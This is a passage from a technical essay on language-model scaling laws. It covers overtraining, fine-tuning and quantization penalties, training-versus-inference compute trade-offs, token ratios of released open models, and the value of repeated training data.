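Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested higher ratios in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any data. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000, and the larger models stopped at 1,000 or below. Loss was still falling at the end of the longest runs. The lines of loss against compute for ratios from 20 to 500 were nearly parallel, as in Gadre and colleagues' experiments.

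Sardana and colleagues read the continuing fall in loss as evidence against researcher Harm de Vries's claim that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can't match the optimal model however long it trains. In their runs, loss had not levelled off by 10,000 tokens per parameter. This doesn't rule out a lower limit on size, because under the Chinchilla law the loss of a model of a given size falls ever more slowly towards a floor without reaching it.

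Sardana and colleagues then fitted the Chinchilla formula to their runs several times, each time including runs with more tokens per parameter. The fitted curves became flatter as they added more extreme runs. For the 150-million-parameter model, the constants fitted at ratios up to 100 imply that going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by roughly 0.55 nats, while those fitted to all the runs imply roughly 0.35. So a fit made at ordinary ratios overstates how much extra tokens lower the loss. Even the fit to all the data failed to match the long runs of the smallest model, and they conclude that the formula is too rigid to describe small and large models together at such ratios. Their constants are also less certain than Hoffmann and colleagues', because they come from 47 runs rather than 400.

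These fits make it possible to see how far the waste factors depend on the constants. Close to the optimum, the factor is approximately

exp((α + β) × (ln m)² / 8),

so what matters most is the sum of the two exponents. Applying the full formula to each published fit gives the following:

| Fit | α + β | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.71 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 31 |
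| Skaling law, Farseer runs | 0.71 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 26 |
| Gadre and colleagues, RedPajama | 0.54 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 17 |
| Gadre and colleagues, C4 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.42 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Sardana and colleagues, ratios up to 100 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Videau and colleagues' Skaling law belongs in this table even though it has an extra constant, the outer exponent k. This exponent raises F(m) to the power k, but it also multiplies the frontier exponent by k, so the two effects cancel when loss is converted to compute.

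Tenfold overtraining wastes little compute in every fit, with a waste factor between 1.1 and 1.6. At m = 1,000, the estimates differ by a factor of ten. In Sardana and colleagues' data, adding the extreme runs raises the estimated waste at every m, which supports their warning about ordinary fits. But their final estimate is still well below that of the refitted Chinchilla law, so 5.4 and 31 are better read as high estimates than as central ones. Each row measures m relative to the optimum of its own fit, which narrows the disagreement somewhat. The RedPajama fit has its optimum at 7.4 tokens per parameter, so any given model has a larger m under that fit than under one with an optimum of 20.

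Audio models provide a test of even heavier overtraining. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) converted speech into tokens, mixed them with text tokens, and trained 64 models at budgets of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to find the best split of compute between model size and data. They then did four larger training runs, called SODA, on 500 billion tokens each.

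They describe the smallest SODA model as overtrained 940 times. That number compares its 500 billion tokens with the 0.53 billion that would be optimal for a model of its size. The factor m instead compares token ratios at equal compute. The two measures coincide when the optimal ratio is constant, but for these audio tokens it rises with compute, from about 13 tokens per parameter at 10^20 FLOP to about 58 at 10^23. Using that trend gives much lower values of m:

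| Parameters | Tokens relative to the best number for that size | Approximate m at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 940 | 210 |
| 600 million | 90 | 35 |
| 1.7 billion | 18 | 10 |
| 4 billion | 4.5 | 3.5 |

All four models had a higher loss than the frontier extrapolated from the smaller runs, and the more overtrained models were further above it, which is the expected direction. But Manakul and colleagues fitted that frontier as a power law with no irreducible loss, so it falls toward zero, and at large budgets even a compute-optimal model would probably have a loss above it.

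When Manakul and colleagues fitted the full Chinchilla formula, which includes an irreducible loss, the error went the other way. All four models reached a lower loss than predicted for their degree of overtraining, and the two largest reached a lower loss than the formula predicted even for compute-optimal models. The fitted exponents were steep, at 0.68 for model size and 0.44 for data, and would imply a waste factor of about 16 at m = 100. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the true irreducible loss may be lower than their estimate of 3.17 nats, or that the exponents change at larger scale. The SODA runs also passed over their data about four times, which the formula doesn't account for. The runs are evidence that overtraining has a penalty, but they can't be used to measure it.

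### Harder fine-tuning

The drawback of overtraining discussed so far is a higher pretraining loss. For a model that has only been pretrained, loss is a good guide to ability. Gadre and colleagues and Sardana and colleagues both found that average scores on standard benchmarks closely follow it. But developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, for instance to follow instructions. A low pretraining loss is less useful if the model loses more of its ability during fine-tuning.

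In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. They fine-tuned several of these copies on the same data, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on a dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its performance fell to the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which had used half as much pretraining compute.

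The copies all came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise degraded it. At first the gains from longer training outweighed this effect, but eventually more training made the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

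They explain it with a simplified network that learns features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. It also exposes the network to noise in one more direction, which adds at least 2ds²σ to the error, where d is the network's dimension and s is the size of the noise. Later features are weaker, so σ eventually falls below 2ds², and each new feature then adds more error than it removes once noise is added.

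A smaller fine-tuning learning rate changes the parameters less and can delay the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for performance on the new task, and they show results on six tasks for the 30-million-parameter model. Long pretraining still hurt performance on the new task in two of the six cases, and it worsened the prediction of ordinary web text in four.

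The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence against the effect, because that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B's results began to fall after 2,300. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, so they don't show how overtraining affects a model that goes through a modern developer's full training process.

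### Damage from low-precision storage

Developers often make a trained model cheaper to run through post-training quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This rounds every parameter slightly, so it resembles the noise in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized each of them to several precisions. For models trained at 16 bits, they found that quantization adds a loss of about

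δ = c × (D^p / N^q) × e^(−b/w),

where b is the number of bits after quantization and c, p, q and w are fitted constants. Since p and q came out similar, the added loss depends mainly on the token ratio. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the damage, and two other quantization methods gave the same pattern.

This damage can make extra training harmful. More tokens reduce the data penalty, B/D^β, but increase δ. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero shows that the loss after quantization is lowest when

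p × δ = β × B/D^β.

Beyond that point, each additional token increases the damage from quantization more than it reduces the data penalty. In the experiments, the smallest models passed this point at the lowest precisions. The point comes later at higher precision or with more parameters. Kumar and colleagues also found that training at low precision makes a model more robust to later quantization, so a developer can avoid some of the damage. They present their trends as suggestive because they used one architecture and measured only loss.

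The strongest objection is that quantization damage may depend more on the learning rate than on the number of training tokens. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured this damage at hundreds of points during the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for most of its 11 trillion tokens. Its damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. If token count were the main cause, the damage should have kept growing throughout.

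A controlled experiment by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also supports this. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Quantization damaged the finished models by similar amounts, even though the longest run used about eight times as many tokens as the shortest. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Under the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, damage again grew with the number of tokens. When they used a constant rate followed by a short decay instead, damage stayed stable in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter one, and the loss before quantization was lower.

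Token count may still have some effect, since quantization damage grew in the smaller model and rose slightly even while the learning rate was constant. But the damage seems to depend more on how a developer ends training than on the overtraining factor. Averaging the parameters of several trained versions of a model also reduced it. Two developers with the same m could therefore see quite different amounts of damage when they store their models at 4 bits.

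## Why do developers overtrain, and how far have they gone?

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and larger models cost more to run. Whether overtraining saves money overall therefore depends on how much use the developer expects.

### The lifetime-cost formula

Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only the forward pass and so costs about 2N operations per token. Both the tokens a user sends and the tokens the model writes count. If D_inf tokens pass through a model over its lifetime, training and inference together cost

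6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf.

Sardana and colleagues looked for the N and D that minimise this total for a given loss. They assumed that models with the same loss get the same amount of use, whatever their size, but noted that a smaller model may get more because it answers faster.

Let r be the ratio of inference compute to training compute, which is D_inf/(3D). At the minimum,

α × A/N^α = (1 + r) × β × B/D^β.

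With no inference, r is zero and this condition gives the compute-optimal split. With inference, making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of both training and inference compute, while using 1% fewer training tokens saves only training compute. The developer should therefore train a smaller model on more tokens, accepting a larger size penalty in exchange for a smaller data penalty.

Sardana and colleagues proved that no general formula gives the best D directly from D_inf, so they solved the problem numerically. The table below gives numerical solutions using the refitted Chinchilla constants. Every row reaches a loss of 1.921 nats, the leader's loss in the running example.

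| Expected use (tokens) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 17 | 6.0 × 10^24 | – |
| 1 trillion | 218 billion | 4.6 trillion | 21 | 6.0 × 10^24 | under 1% |
| 10 trillion | 150 billion | 7.4 trillion | 49 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 11% |
| 100 trillion | 87 billion | 21 trillion | 240 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 48% |
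| 1,000 trillion | 58 billion | 85 trillion | 1,450 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 70% |

The saving is relative to serving the same tokens with the compute-optimal model, which has 240 billion parameters. At 1 trillion tokens served, the adjustment hardly matters. At 1,000 trillion tokens, the best model has about a quarter as many parameters as the compute-optimal one and takes five times as much compute to train.

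The overtraining factor, m, follows from r alone. Putting the two penalties of a model overtrained by m into the condition above gives

m = (1 + r)^(2/(α+β)).

With the refitted constants, the exponent is 2.8. A developer who uses as much compute on inference as on training should then overtrain by a factor of 7, and one who uses four times as much on inference should overtrain by a factor of about 90. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their own runs, equal compute on training and inference gives a factor of 27 instead of 7, because overtraining takes less extra compute under a flatter law.

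The same formula works for money if r is the ratio of inference cost to training cost. Minimising cost instead of operations can change the answer a great deal, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating. In their example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects 5 trillion tokens of use. The developer would minimise operations by training 16.4 billion parameters on 3.27 trillion tokens, but would minimise cost by training 8.6 billion on 12.1 trillion, which cuts the bill by 58%. These figures depend on the original Chinchilla constants and on prices at the time of the study.

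Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, object that the method is impractical because developers must forecast a model's lifetime use before training it. They add that developers often choose a model's size to fit the memory of the device that will run it, then train on all the data they have. They propose minimising loss under separate limits on parameters, training tokens and response time. They found that response time differed by up to 3.5 times among models with the same number of parameters, and that wide, shallow models were faster than narrow, deep ones.

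Future use is hard to forecast, but a rough forecast is enough to show that overtraining is worthwhile. In the table, any expected use of 10 trillion tokens or more justifies a clearly smaller model. The memory argument explains why developers train models of very different sizes on the same number of tokens, which the lifetime formula can't explain.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

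In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated that a developer can cut the compute per generated token about fivefold this way, with no change in loss. Under the original Chinchilla constants, this takes about 16 times as much training compute. Under the refitted constants, a model one fifth the size needs 14 times as much.

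The fivefold saving is a limit they chose rather than a physical one. They counted a trade as efficient while each further 1% cut in inference compute required less than 6% more training compute. By the lifetime-cost formula, making a model 1% smaller at constant loss raises training compute by r%, where r is the ratio of inference to training compute at which that model minimizes total compute. A 6% increase for a 1% cut is therefore worthwhile only if inference will use six times as much compute as training.

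Villalobos and Atkinson also give a broader rule of thumb, that developers can cut inference compute at least tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The rule draws on several techniques, including pruning, which removes parameters from a network after training. Overtraining alone can't save that much, because under the refitted law it cuts inference compute by at most a factor of 6.8.

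A developer can also make the opposite trade by using a weaker model, sampling many answers and keeping the best. Where answers are hard to check, about 28 times the inference compute made up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. Where they are easy to check, as with formal proofs or code that must pass tests, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute was expected to replace 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute.

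### Repeated sampling and the Train-to-Test laws

A developer that knows it will sample many answers to each question can allow for this when it chooses N and D. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Their Train-to-Test laws add a third variable, k, the number of answers the model generates to each question. They measure success by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

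The developer chooses N, D and k to make pass@k as high as possible under two separate limits:

6 × N × D ≤ the training budget,

2 × N × k ≤ the inference budget.

Because the inference budget here is compute per token served, the developer doesn't need to forecast total use over the model's lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute needed for one forward pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

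Roberts and colleagues modelled the effect of k in two ways. In the simpler one, they replaced the loss by the average negative logarithm of pass@k and added a term to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

G and γ are new fitted constants here, unrelated to the G and γ of the compute-optimal split. A model that uses its whole inference budget has k = (inference budget)/(2N), so a larger model gets fewer attempts and a larger last term. Minimising over N at a fixed training budget gives

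α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β + γ × G/k^γ.

The extra term on the right moves the optimum towards a smaller model and more training tokens, just as the factor 1 + r does in the lifetime formula.

Their other approach predicts pass@k directly. Calculating pass@k from the average accuracy of one attempt would overstate it, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is 50%. Treating every question alike would then predict a pass@10 of 99.9%, but the true figure is still 50%. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and made its shape depend on the predicted loss.

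They fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints (saved models) with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Of these, 85 came from the experiments of Porian and colleagues. Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21, with many more tokens per parameter. They scored every checkpoint on eight tasks: four public benchmarks and four sets of short questions that they generated with other language models. When extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP, both versions predict that the best model is far smaller than the Chinchilla size and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

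To test the laws, they refitted them to only the 85 older checkpoints and used them to predict the results of the overtrained ones. The first version's predictions were off by 2.8% and the second's by 8.4%, both somewhat too optimistic. They also compared real checkpoints at equal budgets of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 for inference. The best overtrained model beat the compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while one with 455 million scored 27.3%. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

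These results support the direction of the shift better than its size, partly because the comparison depends heavily on the number of attempts. Within the inference budget, the 37-million-parameter model gets 27 attempts, the 455-million one gets two, and the 901-million one, which was the baseline on five tasks, gets one. That largest model had also seen only about 5 tokens per parameter, so it was undertrained by the usual rule of 20. Some scores are also tiny. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the overtrained model won by 0.14% to 0.07%.

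Since overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, fine-tuning might have erased their advantage. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all the checkpoints on three of the benchmarks, and the best overtrained model still performed better on each. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the margin narrowed to 66.8% against 57.6% when the training targets were only the answers. The recommended token ratio also fell somewhat, as Springer and colleagues' experiments would suggest, but it stayed well above Chinchilla's. None of this fine-tuning used reinforcement learning.

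The main limit of pass@k as a target is that it counts a question as solved even if 26 of 27 answers are wrong, so somebody still has to find the right one. A program can do that for code with good tests, but a person who asks for legal advice or a summary usually can't check 27 versions. For such uses, the benefit of extra attempts depends on how well the developer can select among them. The Train-to-Test laws leave out both this and the work of checking. They also count every attempt as 2N compute per token, although longer answers and the memory traffic of a real server change that figure. The laws are therefore a good guide for models that solve checkable problems, but they probably overstate how far a developer should overtrain a general assistant.

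### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes repeated sampling part of training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes this as inference-heavy, since the model has to generate all those attempts before it can be trained on them.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, put the cost at 2N to 6N operations per generated token. Every attempt needs a forward pass, and those the model learns from also need a backward pass. With D_RL for the tokens generated in reinforcement learning and c for a number between 2 and 6, the lifetime cost becomes

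6 × N × D + c × N × D_RL + 2 × N × D_inf.

All three parts are proportional to N, so the earlier formula for m still holds when r includes reinforcement learning. A developer who uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining has an r of at least 1 before any customer uses the model. Under the refitted law, that alone justifies sevenfold overtraining.

The sources give no current figure for how much developers spend on reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, discussing OpenAI's o3 model, wrote that laboratories generally still spent little on it compared with pretraining, but that has probably changed since. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference compute. It typically took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning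 to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Ord concludes that such increases in reinforcement learning will soon become impractical, and that most further gains from this method will come from longer reasoning. If so, D_inf will grow even if the number of users doesn't.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Emberson and Sevilla that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer short of chips has a further reason to keep its model small, because a smaller model can serve more people with the same chips.

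### Token ratios of released models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish how they trained them. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's dataset of such models, from Bian and colleagues, and from developers' own accounts. Those accounts include *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot; DeepSeek's 2026 description of its V4 models; and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi. Alibaba and Zhipu AI published the figures for Qwen3 and GLM-5.

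| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 | Bian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 | Epoch AI |
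| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 1,100 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 | Alibaba |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 | Zhipu AI |
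| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | 20 | 650 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | over 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 | DeepSeek |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 376 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2026 | 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 610 | 4,700 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 | 680 | *K2-Horizon* |
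| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | 5,700 | 5,700 | *K2-Horizon* |
| Flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 2026 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | unknown | unknown | – |

The K2-Horizon parameter counts leave out the embedding tables and the last layer, and the token counts cover pretraining only. A later stage trains the largest model on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, which brings its ratio to about 720 tokens per active parameter.

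Meta trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B on almost the same number of tokens, so their ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of nearly 50. If 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, the larger model was trained on twice the optimal number of tokens and the smaller one on 94 times the optimal number. Comparing one company's flagship with another's small model can therefore mislead readers about which company overtrains more.

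How overtrained a mixture-of-experts model looks depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has exactly Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters if all parameters count, and 33 times that ratio if only active ones do. K2-Horizon's 36B-A4B and 32B models were both trained on 22 trillion tokens. The 36B-A4B model has seven times as many tokens per active parameter, yet it matches the 32B model or stays within a few points of it on every benchmark the team reports. It evidently doesn't behave like a dense model with 4.7 billion parameters. The two models also have different attention layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, but it is a good reason not to calculate m for a sparse model by dividing its tokens per active parameter by 20.

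In *Training open-weight models is becoming more data intensive* (2025), Somala and Edelman of Epoch AI found that tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models were at about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. At that rate, the ratio would have risen from DeepSeek-V3's 400 at the end of 2024 to over 3,000 by late 2026. The three largest 2026 models in the table are at 640 to 710. So few models can't establish a trend, but the ratio for open flagships seems to have risen much more slowly since that analysis.

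### Does the leader or the follower overtrain more?

In the lifetime-cost formula, the best m depends on the ratio of later use to pretraining, and a small training budget doesn't raise that ratio. If a leader and a follower divide their compute between pretraining and use in the same proportions, they should choose the same m, and they stay on one curve. The formula therefore doesn't support the idea that followers overtrain small models because they lack the compute for large ones, while leaders train the largest models they can.

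A leader can have a stronger reason to overtrain than a follower even if its lead in usage is smaller than its lead in compute. If the leader has ten times the follower's pretraining compute and both train at the same m, the leader's model is 3.3 times as large and sees 3.1 times as many tokens. Each token served then takes 3.3 times as much compute, so the leader reaches the follower's ratio of inference to training compute by serving only 3.1 times as many tokens. A leader that serves ten times as many tokens should therefore overtrain more heavily than the follower, and extra reinforcement learning is a further reason to do so.

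Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, state that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to the Chinchilla optimum, to save compute in reinforcement learning and deployment. They make the remark in passing, while discussing how strictly developers should filter text, and give no source. The probable origin is the conversation with Pope on Patel's own podcast, where Pope arrived at a factor of 100 by the following steps:

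1. Total cost is often lowest when its parts are about equal, so pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference should cost roughly the same.
2. An inference token needs a third of the operations of a training token, but chips run less efficiently when generating, at perhaps 30% of the training rate. The two effects nearly cancel, so equal cost means roughly equal numbers of tokens.
3. A frontier model might serve 50 million tokens per second for two months before a successor replaces it. That comes to around 200 trillion tokens, and so to around 200 trillion pretraining tokens.
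4. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule would give it 2 trillion tokens, a hundredth as many.

Pope called this guesswork because laboratories do not report their traffic or their current scaling laws. Patel said someone had told him about a model trained on 150 trillion tokens, but he described the figure as poorly sourced.

Some of the inputs are plausible. *Kimi K3*, which describes an open-weight model from July 2026, reports 104 billion active parameters, close to Pope's assumption. The token count is harder to support because it is more than five times the largest in the table. Training 100 billion parameters on 200 trillion tokens would also take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the training compute that Epoch AI lists for Llama 3.1 405B.

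We can also check the equal-cost rule against the scaling laws, without guessing at traffic. If pretraining takes a third of total compute, r is 2 and the best m is 3^(2/(α+β)). That is 22 with the refitted Chinchilla constants, 97 with the constants Gadre and colleagues fitted to C4, and about 190 with those Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs. A factor of 100 is within this range, so it is a reasonable guess for a developer that uses two thirds of its compute after pretraining. To reach 100 under the refitted law, reinforcement learning and inference would have to use about four times as much compute as pretraining.

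Inference efficiency is another weak point in any such estimate. An operation costs about three times as much in generation as in training by Pope's figure, but 50 times as much by the figure Sardana and colleagues took from a 2022 study of serving. Utilisation depends strongly on how many requests a server processes together, so a developer with enough traffic to fill large batches may pay much less per token than one with few users. That would reduce the leader's reason to overtrain.

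Published multiples also need checking before anyone uses them as evidence. Roberts and colleagues write that Llama 2 7B was trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. But that figure is close to the model's actual number of tokens per parameter, which is 286 (2 trillion tokens divided by 7 billion parameters). This is about 14 times a recommended ratio of 20.

Followers also have reasons to overtrain. A follower that releases open weights may want people to run its models on their own hardware. The memory of a phone or a single graphics card then limits N, however small the follower's own inference bill is. *K2-Horizon* gives phones as the target for its 0.9-billion-parameter model, which has one of the highest ratios in the table. However, Pope noted that a developer should discount its forecast of use by the chance that the model is uncompetitive and goes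 unused. This risk is presumably greater for a developer that is already behind.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that followers overtrain and leaders don't. Open flagships have tokens-per-parameter ratios 30 to 40 times Chinchilla's if only active parameters count, and about 1 to 2 times if all parameters do. For the closed leaders, there is a strong argument for heavy overtraining and an estimate of up to 100 times, but no disclosed figures. A comparison of loss depends on which developer overtrains more. Under the refitted law, a leader with m = 100 and a follower with m = 30 use 5.4 and 2.6 times the compute that optimal training would need to reach the same loss, so overtraining would roughly halve the leader's advantage in effective compute. If the two values were swapped, overtraining would roughly double it.

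## What is a repeated token worth?

A developer that overtrains heavily may need more training tokens than it has unique ones, and must then repeat some. The Chinchilla law can't predict the effect of repetition, because it counts repeated tokens as new.

A model learns less from a second pass over a text than from new text, because the second pass contains no new information about the language. Repetition also gives the model another chance to memorise details of those particular documents, which lowers the loss on them but can raise the loss on unseen text. The scaling laws that researchers have proposed for repeated data differ mainly in whether they allow for this second effect, called overfitting.

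U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes over them after the first. The model therefore trains for 1 + R epochs, on a total of D = U × (1 + R) tokens.

### Effective data

Muennighoff and Rush (2025), who first published their law with colleagues in 2023, replace D in the data penalty with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*)).

The fitted constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. After R repeats, one more repeated token is worth exp(−R/R*) of a fresh token. This value is close to 1 at first, so D′ is close to D. As R grows, the value falls towards zero and D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*).

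The study comprised about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. The runs varied the compute budget and the amount of repetition. At equal compute, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on unique text. The fitted R* was about 15, which gives these values:

| Epochs | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Value of the next repeated token |
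|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

The leader in the running example needs 4.2 trillion tokens. With only 2 trillion unique tokens, it would train for 2.1 epochs and have 4.1 trillion effective tokens. Its loss would rise by about 0.0003 nats, so by this formula tokens seen a second time are almost as useful as new ones.

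Muennighoff and Rush apply a matching discount to parameters, because a model can be too large for its text. Let M be the compute-optimal model size for U tokens. A larger model counts as having only

N′ = M + M × S* × (1 − exp(−S/S*))

parameters, where S = N/M − 1 and the fitted S* is 5.3. A model ten times larger than M counts as 5.3 times larger, and no model can count as more than 6.3 times larger. With both discounts in place, the law recommends spending extra compute on smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla law would.

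### The cost of overfitting

Under the effective-data formula, more repetition can stop helping, but it can't raise the loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it often does. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs alone, then used it to predict the other runs as if all their tokens were fresh. The measured losses were higher than predicted, and the excess was larger for bigger models and smaller collections of text. Their simplest law adds this excess as a penalty:

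L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

Repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the data penalty here, but each extra pass also adds to the overfitting penalty. The fitted coefficient of the overfitting penalty, P, is 0.023, so an extra pass adds about 0.001 nats with 20 unique tokens per parameter and 0.023 nats with one.

This single constant explains 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula refitted to the same runs. A version with four constants explains 99%. In that version the penalty grows as R^1.7, so doubling the number of extra passes roughly triples the penalty.

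Lovelace and colleagues also tested the model size and number of epochs that each law predicts to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For the Chinchilla law, these were 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. For the effective-data law, they were 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave 19.3. For their own law, they were 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave 17.7, a loss 0.09 nats lower than with the effective-data law.

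They trace the older law's opposite recommendation to the constants it started from. Muennighoff and Rush took A, B, E, α and β from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and those constants explain only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs. Constants refitted to those runs explain 99%. With the refitted constants, S* rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, which removes the discount on excess parameters, and the law then favors larger models and fewer epochs. The discount seems to have been compensating for the poor fit of the borrowed constants.

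The value of a repeated token also depends on training settings such as weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%, to 0.007. The stronger setting raised the loss of single-epoch runs, so it helps only when a developer repeats text heavily.

R* changes with the recipe too. On these runs it was 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14 with strong weight decay, and on Muennighoff and Rush's own runs, including those of up to 64 epochs, it was 24. With R* at 7.8 instead of the familiar 15, ten epochs are worth 6.3 fresh passes instead of 7.8, and forty are worth 8.7 instead of 15. The familiar R* therefore describes one set of runs, not text in general.

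### Measuring the value directly

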